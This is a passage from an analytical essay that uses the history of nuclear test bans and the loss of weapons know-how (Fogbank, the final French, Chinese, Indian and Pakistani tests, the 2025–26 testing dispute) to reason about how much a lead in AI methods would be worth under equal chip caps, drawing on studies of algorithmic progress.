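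Their idea remains influential in research on disarmament. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make it harder for a disarmed state to rebuild its weapons. The test ban requires much less than disarmament. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the laboratories might do little more than look after old weapons, but the new American and British warhead programs give younger designers some of the practice they would otherwise lack. Those designers still cannot find out from a nuclear test that they were wrong.

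### Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in several American warheads, including the W76. The United States once made it, lost the ability to do so, and had to recover it when the W76 needed refurbishment. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes most of what happened:

- **1980s.** The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank but kept few records of the process.
- **1990s.** Production stopped, and the government dismantled the facilities except for a small pilot plant. Almost all the experienced staff eventually retired or left.
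- **2000.** NNSA identified Fogbank as one of the greatest risks to the W76 program. It planned to open a new facility by March 2005, which would allow two years of practice, and to experiment at the pilot plant in the meantime. It considered a substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that it could repeat what it had done before.
- **2003–2004.** NNSA moved money from the pilot plant to other weapons programs, then resumed some of the work. Staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the material.
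- **About 2006.** The new facility started operating a year late, after a dispute over safety rules. Staff had only half the planned time to relearn the process.
- **March 2007.** NNSA found problems in the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue" and revived the search for a substitute, but it could not meet its September deadline.
- **September 2008.** NNSA completed the first refurbished W76, a year late.

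The extra cost was $69 million, about 2 percent of the program's estimated cost of $3.1 billion. NNSA spent $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on the substitute and $24 million on keeping its warhead assembly plant in Texas ready while it waited. Some accounts give a total of $92 million because they count the substitute twice. The Navy waited more than a year, however. It had planned to start putting refurbished warheads on submarines in April 2008 but had not received any by late May 2009, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009).

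The usual explanation for the bad batches is that the original Fogbank contained a useful impurity. According to the popular history site Historic Mysteries, modern cleaning methods removed the substance that produced it, and the original makers had not known how important it was. This is a weak source, but *Curating the Stockpile*, by the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, also singles out the impurity in its comments on a 2009 Los Alamos article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. If the explanation is right, better records might not have helped, since nobody would have thought to write the impurity down, and even retired staff might not have been able to explain what was wrong.

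In August 2009 NNSA said it had never lost the recipe, although it conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made the restart harder. It also said the new material was at least as good as the old, in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). NNSA had an obvious interest in saying so, but GAO also put much of the blame on management, pointing out that the delay in opening the facility almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. With two full years of practice, the staff might have solved the problem on time.

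According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, advocates of replacement warheads took the loss as a sign that the country could not go on refurbishing old ones. The group itself thought the recovery showed that the country could, and that the problem had only needed some attention.

The ability to make Fogbank disappeared when a factory closed and its staff left. The test ban did not cause this loss, because the treaty does not restrict the manufacture of weapon materials. The case is therefore good evidence that know-how can decay without practice, but not that a ban on explosions is enough to make it decay. A bad batch of material is also easier to notice than a decline in a designer's judgment.

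### Does the loss of skills make states more equal?

The designers who learned their trade through testing are now at or near the end of their careers. Someone who joined a laboratory at 27 and had ten years of training by the last American test in 1992 would be 71 in 2026, and someone with five years' experience by then would be 66.

Whether this reduces inequality depends on how quickly other countries lose their own skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state A starts with 100 units of practical know-how, state B with 25 and state C with none. The table shows what would remain after thirty years.

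| Yearly loss | A | B | C | A's know-how compared with B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 25 | 0 | 4 times |
| A and B both lose 2 percent | 55 | 14 | 0 | 4 times |
| A loses 1 percent, B loses 2 percent | 74 | 14 | 0 | 5.4 times |

In both cases A moves closer to C, which has no such skills to lose. But A's relative lead over B stays the same if their skills decay at the same rate, and grows if A preserves its skills better. Decay alone therefore doesn't show that a ban makes experienced states more equal.

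The United States has worked hard to slow its loss of know-how. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has a research centre that collects past data and puts it in context for future work, and its scientists are adapting older computer codes. Simulation has also replaced some experience. In 2000 the laboratory could not show conclusively with its models that a substitute for Fogbank would behave the same way, but by 2007 the models had improved enough for NNSA to pursue one. NNSA still went on using Fogbank, which the Navy had preferred because of its record in nuclear tests.

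Russia stopped testing two years before the United States, and China four years after, so both face a similar wave of retirements. If they have spent less on archives, simulation and training, the American lead may have grown even as American designers lost experience. But the laboratory staff MacKenzie and Spinardi listed had all worked in the United States or Britain, and secrecy makes it hard to learn how well Russian or Chinese designers have passed on their skills.

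The public evidence suggests that the United States has lost hands-on experience that no archive can fully replace, but has kept enough money and expertise to recover some abilities when it needs them. Relearning how to make Fogbank took years and caused a costly delay that a poorer country might not have been able to afford. Under an AI chip cap, developers would keep training models, so they would be less likely to lose their skills through lack of practice.

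## What states did: last tests, refusals and getting know-how from others

Governments seldom say how much they value test data, but several have defied strong international opposition to get more of it. France and China carried out their last tests during the treaty talks despite protests, and India and Pakistan accepted economic sanctions when they tested in 1998. Other states obtained know-how from abroad by agreement, by purchase or, according to American investigators, by theft. Governments also test to deter an enemy or to win votes, so their conduct only roughly indicates what they hoped to learn.

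### France's last tests

President François Mitterrand suspended French testing in 1992. On 13 June 1995 his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of up to eight tests, after which France would sign a complete ban. His military advisers had strongly recommended the series, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995).

A French Senate report, written while the tests were under way, explained what France wanted from them:

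- One test would certify the TN75, a warhead for a new class of missile submarine. The 1992 suspension had stopped designers from finishing this work.
- Some tests would try out "robust" designs, which gave up some performance to tolerate ageing and small differences in manufacture. French warheads lasted about twenty years, and France wanted replacements it could trust without further tests.
- Some were full-scale physics experiments, in which designers used many instruments to measure how changes in a weapon affected its behaviour. The results would go into the database for simulation.

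The first explosion took place at Moruroa in the South Pacific on 5 September 1995, with a yield below 20 kilotons. *France's Nuclear Weapons*, from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, reproduces a defence ministry statement that the test's purpose was to develop simulation. After five more tests, Chirac announced on 29 January 1996 that France had stopped testing for good.

French officials openly justified the series by pointing to the test data other countries already had. The Senate report argued that the United States and Russia could stop more easily because they had run far more tests and so had more data. A French defence of the tests, published in The Independent, said the 1992 suspension had come "a little too early" for France to get the data it needed for simulation.

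Some people in France had suggested getting simulation techniques from the United States instead. The Senate report objected that the two countries used different technologies and that France's deterrent had to remain independent. The technical objection is plausible because measurements of American weapons would have been less useful for checking French codes.

Chirac may not have known how much political damage the tests would do. The protests were much larger than his advisers had expected, and strategic analysts thought the political damage almost certainly outweighed the military gain, according to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits*. His decision to test is therefore evidence that France valued the data, but not that it valued the data enough to accept the damage it eventually suffered. He also stopped two tests short of the maximum, either because the designers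 had what they needed or because the last two tests were not worth more protests.

France had other motives too. A commentator in The Independent saw the tests as a display of French independence in the tradition of General de Gaulle and a sign that France feared being left behind technically. But a display of independence would not have required elaborate physics experiments. The French agency that designs the warheads still says the series was indispensable before the move to simulation (CEA (2026)). The agency is defending its own past, but France did later base two new warheads on a concept from these tests.

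The agency also presents France as a champion of the zero-yield ban. France endorsed zero yield only in August 1995, two months after Chirac announced the last series of tests. The position was easier to hold by then, because a state that expects to have its missing data within months gives up less by accepting a strict ban. A deadline for an AI chip cap might create a similar rush to gather data before it takes effect.

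### China's last tests

China carried out its last seven nuclear tests between October 1993 and 29 July 1996, and announced a moratorium starting the day after the final one. It tested about 2.5 times a year in this period, compared with about 1.4 times a year from 1964 to 1992. The faster pace suggests that the approaching ban affected its schedule.

The Chinese government said it was testing to keep its weapons safe and reliable. Western analysts thought China was mainly developing a smaller warhead for a new generation of mobile missiles. The French Senate report also said that China's tests, unlike France's, seemed intended for new types of weapon, though France had an obvious interest in making that comparison.

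If the analysts were right, China used its last tests mainly to finish a weapon, while France used some of its own to prepare for simulation. But China would have needed a warhead for its new missiles even without a treaty, and it has published too little to show how much data it collected for its simulation codes. Because testing did China less political harm than it did France, China's decision to continue is also weaker evidence of how much it valued the data. According to a complaint in the French Senate report, China's tests, some of them very powerful, had never provoked an outcry like the one against France.

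### India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998

India prepared to test in late 1995, as negotiators were moving toward a treaty text, but held back after American satellites spotted the preparations and Washington objected. A coalition led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party took office in March 1998. On 11 May India exploded three devices at once in the Rajasthan desert, and two days later it exploded two more.

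| Indian device | Date | Yield India announced |
|---|---|---|
| Thermonuclear device | 11 May 1998 | 45 kilotons |
| Fission device | 11 May 1998 | 12 kilotons |
| Three small devices | 11 and 13 May 1998 | Less than 1 kiloton each |

In its first announcement, the Indian government said the tests had produced a valuable database for designing weapons of different yields and would help Indian scientists develop a sound ability to simulate them. It said the explosions of 13 May had provided more data for simulation, then declared the series complete and announced a moratorium. Less than two years earlier, India's ambassador had complained in Geneva about the nuclear-weapon states' simulation methods, which India now said it was acquiring too.

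Rajagopala Chidambaram, who headed India's atomic energy program, later said that India could build weapons of up to about 200 kilotons, more than four times the yield announced for its largest device. Indian scientists said they had limited that yield to protect nearby villages, so a more powerful version might not need a radically different design. Even so, India would be relying on one thermonuclear test, whereas the established nuclear powers had checked their codes against many.

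Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May 1998 and said it had exploded six devices. India had exploded five that year and one in 1974, so matching its total made a political point. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif said that Pakistan had settled the score with India. Seismologists abroad estimated much smaller yields than Pakistan announced.

Pakistan could have been fairly sure of having a working bomb before May 1998, so it had less need of test data. For years it had carried out "cold tests", in which explosives compress a mock weapon core without starting a chain reaction. China had also reportedly given it the design of a bomb that China had already tested. Pakistan tested fifteen days after India's last explosion mainly because its government felt it had to respond, though the tests doubtless gave its designers useful measurements.

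India's decision also had political causes. The ruling party had promised in its election program to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. In a letter to President Clinton, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee justified the tests by citing China's nuclear weapons and Pakistan's hostility. Pressure on India was also growing because the treaty's members were due to meet in 1999 to discuss how to bring it into force. If India expected to have to join eventually, it made sense to get the test data first.

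In April 2018, seven months after North Korea's largest nuclear test, Kim Jong Un announced that the country no longer needed to test. Such announcements are weak evidence of what a country's weapons designers can do, because a government that wants to stop testing for diplomatic reasons can always say it has learned enough.

### The dispute over India's thermonuclear test

India's claim to have enough data depends heavily on whether its thermonuclear device worked. If only the first stage of such a weapon works properly, it still produces a nuclear explosion, but the yield is much lower than intended and the designers have no successful second stage to check their codes against.

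Doubts about the official yield began almost immediately. Many seismologists outside India estimated that the explosions of 11 May had a combined yield of roughly 10 to 15 kilotons, while the official figures add up to more than 57. Indian scientists replied that shock waves from the two larger explosions, about a kilometre apart, had partly cancelled each other out, and that radioactive samples from the site confirmed the official yield.

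In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated preparations at the test site for India's defence research organisation, said that the thermonuclear device had fallen far short of its intended yield. Part of his evidence was that the smaller fission device had left a large crater, while the shaft that held the thermonuclear device had survived largely intact. He argued that India should test again before it considered joining the treaty.

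The government rejected Santhanam's account. Chidambaram and his successor, Anil Kakodkar, held a press conference to defend the original figures, and other officials said Santhanam had not been in a position to know the details of the design. But P. K. Iyengar, an earlier head of the atomic energy program, had also suggested that the fusion fuel burned only partially.

Each side had something to gain from its account, since Chidambaram was defending his own program and Santhanam opposed the treaty and wanted more tests. Much of the information that could settle the matter is secret, so outsiders cannot rule out either account. Foreign seismic estimates support Santhanam's account, but the geology of the site and the simultaneous explosions make them uncertain.

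India did not test again after Santhanam spoke. It may have trusted the thermonuclear design, or thought that simpler weapons were enough to deter China and Pakistan. In 2008 the United States had also persuaded other suppliers to resume nuclear trade with India, partly because of India's moratorium on testing, and a new test would have put that arrangement at risk. India apparently decided that being more certain about one type of weapon did not justify the risk.

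### Sharing among allies

Britain has probably gained more from another country's retained know-how than any other state. The United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets with it in 1946. Britain then developed its own hydrogen bomb and successfully tested it in November 1957, and the two governments signed a new cooperation agreement the following year. The order of events suggests that the United States was more willing to share once Britain had shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb alone.

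Britain soon began producing a warhead based on an American one. It carried out 24 tests in Nevada with the Americans, and its current submarine warhead is believed to be closely related to the American W76. In 2024 the two countries removed the expiry date from the part of their agreement that had needed regular renewal.

The arrangement also made Britain dependent on the United States. The French Senate report described Britain's testing decisions as closely tied to American ones. When Congress halted testing in 1992, Britain lost its test site and had to cancel the explosions it had planned there.

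France received less help, and more discreetly. From the 1970s, American officials gave French designers what insiders called "negative guidance". The French described an approach, and the Americans indicated whether it was a mistake without supplying a solution. In June 1996, a few months after its last test and with its own data secured, France agreed to closer cooperation with the United States, exchanging information on maintaining weapons without testing. Since 2010 it has also worked with Britain on a shared X-ray facility in Burgundy, where each country can keep its results to itself.

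American intelligence believed that China had given Pakistan a complete bomb design in the early 1980s. Some evidence appeared in 2004, when Libya handed over weapon drawings it had obtained from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and some of the documents were in Chinese. If Pakistan did receive the design, it gained the result of at least one Chinese test without having to conduct its own. It still had to produce the nuclear material and learn to manufacture the parts.

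In all of these cases, the leading state chose who would benefit. Sharing with an ally can reduce the inequality between the two while leaving a rival further behind. Britain, for example, could benefit from the American archive, while China could not.

### American computers in Russian laboratories

Russia had plenty of test data but lacked fast computers. Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, said the United States had promised Russia access to advanced computers in return for supporting the test ban. American officials denied this. In 1996 the US government declined to approve proposed computer sales to Russia's two weapon design laboratories because it feared the machines would support weapons work.

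The laboratories got computers anyway. Silicon Graphics sold four machines to the laboratory at Snezhinsk, and an IBM computer reached the one at Sarov through a Moscow dealer. In January 1997 Mikhailov announced the purchases and said the computers would help Russia maintain its weapons under the ban. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine, and Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003.

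The machines let Russian scientists run larger calculations and compare the results with their own large archive of test data. But the machines were far slower than the American ASCI Red, and Russia could have built computers like these later by linking commercial processors. The sales probably saved the laboratories time. No public evidence links the sales to a particular Russian warhead.

### The Cox report

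In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published the declassified part of its report on Chinese espionage. The committee accused China of stealing design information on seven American thermonuclear warheads, including the W88, the most modern submarine warhead. It concluded that China's design information was now on a par with America's. It also worried that American computers and weapon codes could help China modernise its arsenal without tests.

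Part of the evidence was a Chinese document that an informant gave the Central Intelligence Agency in 1995. It contained secret details of the W88, so some information had certainly leaked. But American intelligence later concluded that the Chinese government had probably sent the informant, and nobody could say for certain why China would reveal what it knew.

The American intelligence agencies' own damage assessment, published a month before the Cox report, was more cautious. The agencies agreed that China had obtained secret information by espionage and that this information had probably sped up its work. But Chinese scientists had also learned from publications, foreign contacts and their own research, and the agencies could not tell how much each source had contributed. They did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints, and they saw no sign yet that the espionage had led to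 a newly deployed weapon.

The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who worked on two of the American reviews of the test ban, criticised the Cox report in a Stanford University assessment later in 1999. He objected that the committee had either exaggerated the effect of the losses or not explained it. Richard Garwin, who also worked on those reviews, argued that China had little reason to copy American warheads when it had already tested designs of its own.

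Investigators searching for a culprit focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied weapon codes onto portable tapes, but prosecutors never charged him with giving secrets to China. After nine months in jail, Lee pleaded guilty in September 2000 to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

If China stole details of the W88 before 1992, it could have used them to guide its last tests. Any details it had not tested by July 1996 would have been harder to use, because a design that worked in another country's tests still has to work with the materials and manufacturing of the country that copies it. A test ban therefore makes stolen designs less useful.

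### Russia's withdrawal and the American order to test

In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the test ban. Russian officials said they were copying the United States, which had signed but never ratified. They promised to keep their monitoring stations running and not to test unless the Americans did. The decision came during Russia's war against Ukraine, when relations with Washington were at their worst in decades. It is better explained as a political signal than as an attempt to get test data.

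On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programs. Even specialists did not know what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, is responsible for nuclear tests. Russia had also just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, so Trump might have been thinking of delivery systems, which the United States tests regularly.

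Trump's officials gave different explanations. Vice President JD Vance said the arsenal worked but the country had to keep making sure that it did. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called a resumption of testing responsible. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department would have to carry out the tests, said the tests under discussion were "not nuclear explosions", as Losey reported, and would check the other parts of a weapon.

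The order still had diplomatic effects. On 31 October the United States voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the test ban, according to InDepthNews. A few days later Putin asked officials for proposals on whether Russia should begin preparing to test.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

The US government added a more specific justification in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. DiNanno also said that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

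The United States says the 2020 explosion had a yield of about 10 tons and that China hid it by "decoupling", which means exploding a device in a large underground chamber to weaken the shock wave (VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, 2026). Later in February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the Conference details of a signal that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan recorded on the day of the alleged explosion.

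China denied the US accusation that it had conducted a nuclear test and said the Americans wanted an excuse to resume their own tests, according to Newser's *US Says Nuclear Tests by China, Russia Compel It to Act* (2026). PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that other governments had not confirmed the test by mid-February, though some independent experts had already suspected such activity.

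The independent evidence is inconclusive. The treaty organisation's network detected two small seismic events that day, but both were far below the size it can reliably identify as nuclear, according to Small Wars Journal's *Testing “On An Equal Basis” or a Three-Way Arms Control Agreement* (2026). Rodgers and Bermudez looked for signs of a test in satellite pictures of China's test site in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. They found no proof either way and acknowledged that China could have tested somewhere the pictures did not cover, according to International Business Times UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

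If the accusation is true, China thought a very small test was useful enough to risk being caught. It might have wanted to check its computer codes, study the safety of a new warhead or practise hiding tests, but the accusation alone is not enough to tell which. A single 10-ton explosion could not show that a complete modern thermonuclear weapon works.

American officials said in September that they had been quietly discussing the alleged test and China's growing arsenal with Beijing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In May, France, Britain and the United States had proposed talks among the five nuclear-weapon states on better ways to detect tests of any size. CNN reported in October that China had suggested reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied it.

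American policy was unclear. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear tests (NNSA (2026)). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick (2026)) connected the experiment to the accusation against China. Eight days later the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". At the mission's event, Yeaw repeated the accusation against China and an earlier, disputed one against Russia. Both countries deny conducting such tests, according to the Associated Press (2026).

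In November Trump spoke of "incredible inroads" in talks in Shenzhen and described a vision of nuclear cooperation with Russia and China. But he cast doubt on whether the United States would reduce its own arsenal (Abdalla, 2026, *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*). By early December 2026 the United States had not announced any nuclear explosive test.

### Would new tests help rivals catch up?

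Opponents of renewed testing often argue that it would benefit America's rivals more than the United States. If the United States tested, they say, other countries would too, and those countries would learn more from each new test because they have less data.

Most specialists accept the first step. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, warned that others would follow any American or Russian test in a spiral that might never stop, Newsday reported. The European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025) predicted that renewed testing would add to nuclear competition. These are still forecasts, however. China might decide that its existing warheads are good enough, and India would again have to consider the effect on its nuclear trade.

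To illustrate the second step, suppose again that precision grows with the square root of the number of tests. The table shows what would happen if each country carried out 20 more tests.

| Country | Tests so far | Tests after 20 more | Gain in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (with joint British tests) | 1,054 | 1,074 | 1 percent |
| Russia | 715 | 735 | 1 percent |
| China | 45 | 65 | 20 percent |
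| North Korea | 6 | 26 | 108 percent |
| India | 3 | 23 | 177 percent |

The American advantage over China in precision would fall from a factor of 4.8 to 4.1. The formula does not measure real knowledge. It may understate the American gain, because old tests cannot fully check a new kind of weapon, and the Chinese gain, because a few well-chosen tests could fill gaps in a small archive. Still, its result agrees in direction with the National Academy of Sciences' 2002 judgment.

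One reply from people who favour testing is that restraint does not preserve the American lead if rivals are already cheating. DiNanno and Yeaw accuse China and Russia of learning from secret explosions while the United States holds back, and Yeaw says such tests could help Russia improve its short-range nuclear weapons. This would be a serious problem if the tests were frequent and useful, but the public case against China describes one explosion of about 10 tons, and the National Research Council thought that new types of strategic weapon would probably require tests too large to hide.

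Supporters also think that confidence in American weapons matters more than a lead over other countries. Hegseth said that nuclear conflict becomes less likely "if you know what you have". Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons in the real world rather than rely only on computer models. Tests would also train designers who have never seen one. These arguments are stronger for unfamiliar designs than for the present stockpile, because no yearly assessment has found that an existing weapon needs a test.

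Russia and China might also be ready to test before the United States. Both have expanded their test sites in recent years, and American planners have long estimated that a fully instrumented test in Nevada would take two to three years to prepare. Supporters of testing can fairly answer that this is a reason to prepare the Nevada site better.

The catch-up argument also depends on the size of the tests. In the 1990s, other nuclear-weapon states believed that very small tests would mainly benefit the United States. If testing on "an equal basis" meant very small tests for everyone, American designers might well learn as much as their rivals or more. The argument is much stronger for large explosions, which could let China check new warhead designs and let India find out whether its thermonuclear weapon works.

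## How much know-how is worth when AI chips are equal: measurements and models

Suppose that two states each own 100,000 identical AI chips, and that better methods triple what developers get from a chip every year. If the leader's methods are twelve months ahead, its chips do the work of 300,000 of the follower's. A six-month lead multiplies them by the square root of three, which makes them worth about 173,000. In general, if efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year and the lead is *m* months, the leader's chips are worth

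100,000 × *g*^(*m*/12)

of the follower's chips. Estimates of *g* vary enormously. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and at 60-fold a six-month lead is worth about 775,000 chips.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 132,000 | 173,000 | 300,000 |
| 10-fold | 178,000 | 316,000 | 1,000,000 |
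| 60-fold | 278,000 | 775,000 | 6,000,000 |

The formula uses the lead in methods, but outsiders usually see only the lead in finished models. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that China's best models were several months or more behind America's. Chinese developers also had far fewer chips, so part of that gap would disappear if chips were equal. On the other hand, a follower that copies the leader's models can have better products than its own methods would produce.

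### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The 3-fold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Their 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. They looked only at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

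The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher 2025). Using models released between 2023 and 2025, Scher tracked the smallest training run that had reached each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, or standard tests. The weighted average of the trends was 57-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. Individual trends ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some rested on only two models. Scher expected 20-fold progress the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

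A critic suspected that two wastefully trained models had produced the high result. Scher removed them and still got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. Two other objections are harder to dismiss. Developers may increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and many newer models reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

The two studies also measured different things. Scher measured how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model's level falls. Followers know that level is attainable and can train on the first model's answers. The worked example needs the rate at which the best methods improve, so 775,000 is probably too high. If followers could match an existing model with a sixtieth of the computation a year later, a leader with no more chips than they had would struggle to stay six months ahead.

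Prices are an even less direct measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites price falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for a fixed capability, but notes that cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions contribute to them.

In the 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess was that efficiency across all stages of training grew 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Much of the gain probably came from better training data rather than better algorithms. Ho also acknowledged that the 2024 study had treated all developers as equally efficient at any given time, and that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. That assumption is a particular problem for studying a chip cap, because the study needs to measure how much developers differ.

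### How much developers differ

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure those differences. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on one broad benchmark, and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from training compute, release date, the developer and the individual model.

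Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much from their computation as others. This gap is much larger than the advantage in most of the worked example, but it is a poor measure of general skill. Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its computation as small developers did, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose methods other companies have adopted, got only 2.3 times as much. Specialising in small models may explain part of this difference. Efficiency also varied by a factor of 41 between models from the same developer, so a company does not apply one fixed level of know-how to everything it trains.

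Among the best models available, training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods that spread through the whole industry added a factor of only 7.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a firm or country is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

An equal cap would remove most of the difference in computation. Know-how would then explain most of the remaining difference between the two states' best models, even if neither state got any better at using its chips.

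### How much computation researchers need to find new methods

A cap might also slow the search for better methods, since researchers need chips for experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this with 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or China's DeepSeek-V3, two leading 2024 models whose developers had published extensive details.

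For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. Barnett also estimated how many operations per second the researchers' hardware could perform. Some researchers supplied figures privately, and some papers gave too little detail for the hardware estimate. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

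Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Researchers could check them with short runs, but some runs needed a lot of hardware. One used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that each perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half needed no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

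A national cap of 100,000 chips would be far looser. That many H100s, running at 40 percent of full speed, could repeat every experiment on Barnett's list in about ten hours.

However, developing new methods is taking more computation. Excluding innovations that needed almost no FLOP, the computation used to develop a new method grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the hardware capacity used grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Computation became only about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so lower prices alone do not explain the growth. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s or 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thought caps at those levels might slow progress.

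The data have several gaps:

- Papers report successful experiments. Researchers may have spent much more on ideas that failed.
- Barnett counted the first paper on each innovation, leaving out both the earlier work it built on and later tests at larger scale.
- The list omits secret methods from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which run some of the largest experiments.
- It covers only pretraining, although developers have also made large gains in later stages of training.
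- Developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for its model.

Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and large-scale tests, so it understates how much computation the research used. But researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so the research might have needed less computation than it used.

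### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Counting innovations gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much individual methods contributed and found that a few changes accounted for most of the gain, mainly in large training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with newer and older methods and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same accuracy. Most individual changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Even after adding published estimates for methods they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

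Much of the discrepancy arose because the gains were greater in larger training runs. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much computation as an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the large training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from switching to the Transformer and from a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training data.

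This is compatible with Barnett's finding. Inventing the Transformer took little compute, but most of its value appeared in training runs hundreds of times larger than the original experiments. Finding out which ideas from small experiments will work at that scale takes a lot of compute. A leader that has already done large training runs knows which ideas worked in them, and its rivals may have to use scarce chips to find out.

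A cap of 100,000 chips would still allow large runs, so both states could keep using methods that work best at scale. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computation, including regulatory ones, might substantially slow future progress. In their reconstruction, the methods whose benefits did not depend on scale improved efficiency only 2.6-fold in eleven years, or about 9 percent a year. If only those methods kept improving under a cap, at the same rate, a state with a six-month lead could do with 100,000 chips what its rival would need about 104,000 to do.

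That figure is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out better data, later stages of training and any new designs that developers might discover under the cap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports gains of up to 3.5-fold from methods that work even with little computation, though it too found that the most valuable advances depended on scale.

The estimate for large runs is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues experimented with models of at most 29 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and extrapolated the results to training runs many thousands of times larger, so a small error in the trend would have a large effect on the estimate. Ho found the argument persuasive but did not think a single study could settle it.

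### Gan's model of catching up

The value of a lead also depends on how long it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a follower would need to catch a leader that has stopped developing more capable AI. The paper is about a pause in AI development, but its equations are also useful for thinking about equal chips.

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a certain amount of progress each month, written *a* in the simplest version. It also learns from the leader, through what Gan calls diffusion, and each month this closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G*. The follower's monthly progress is therefore

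*a* + δ*G*

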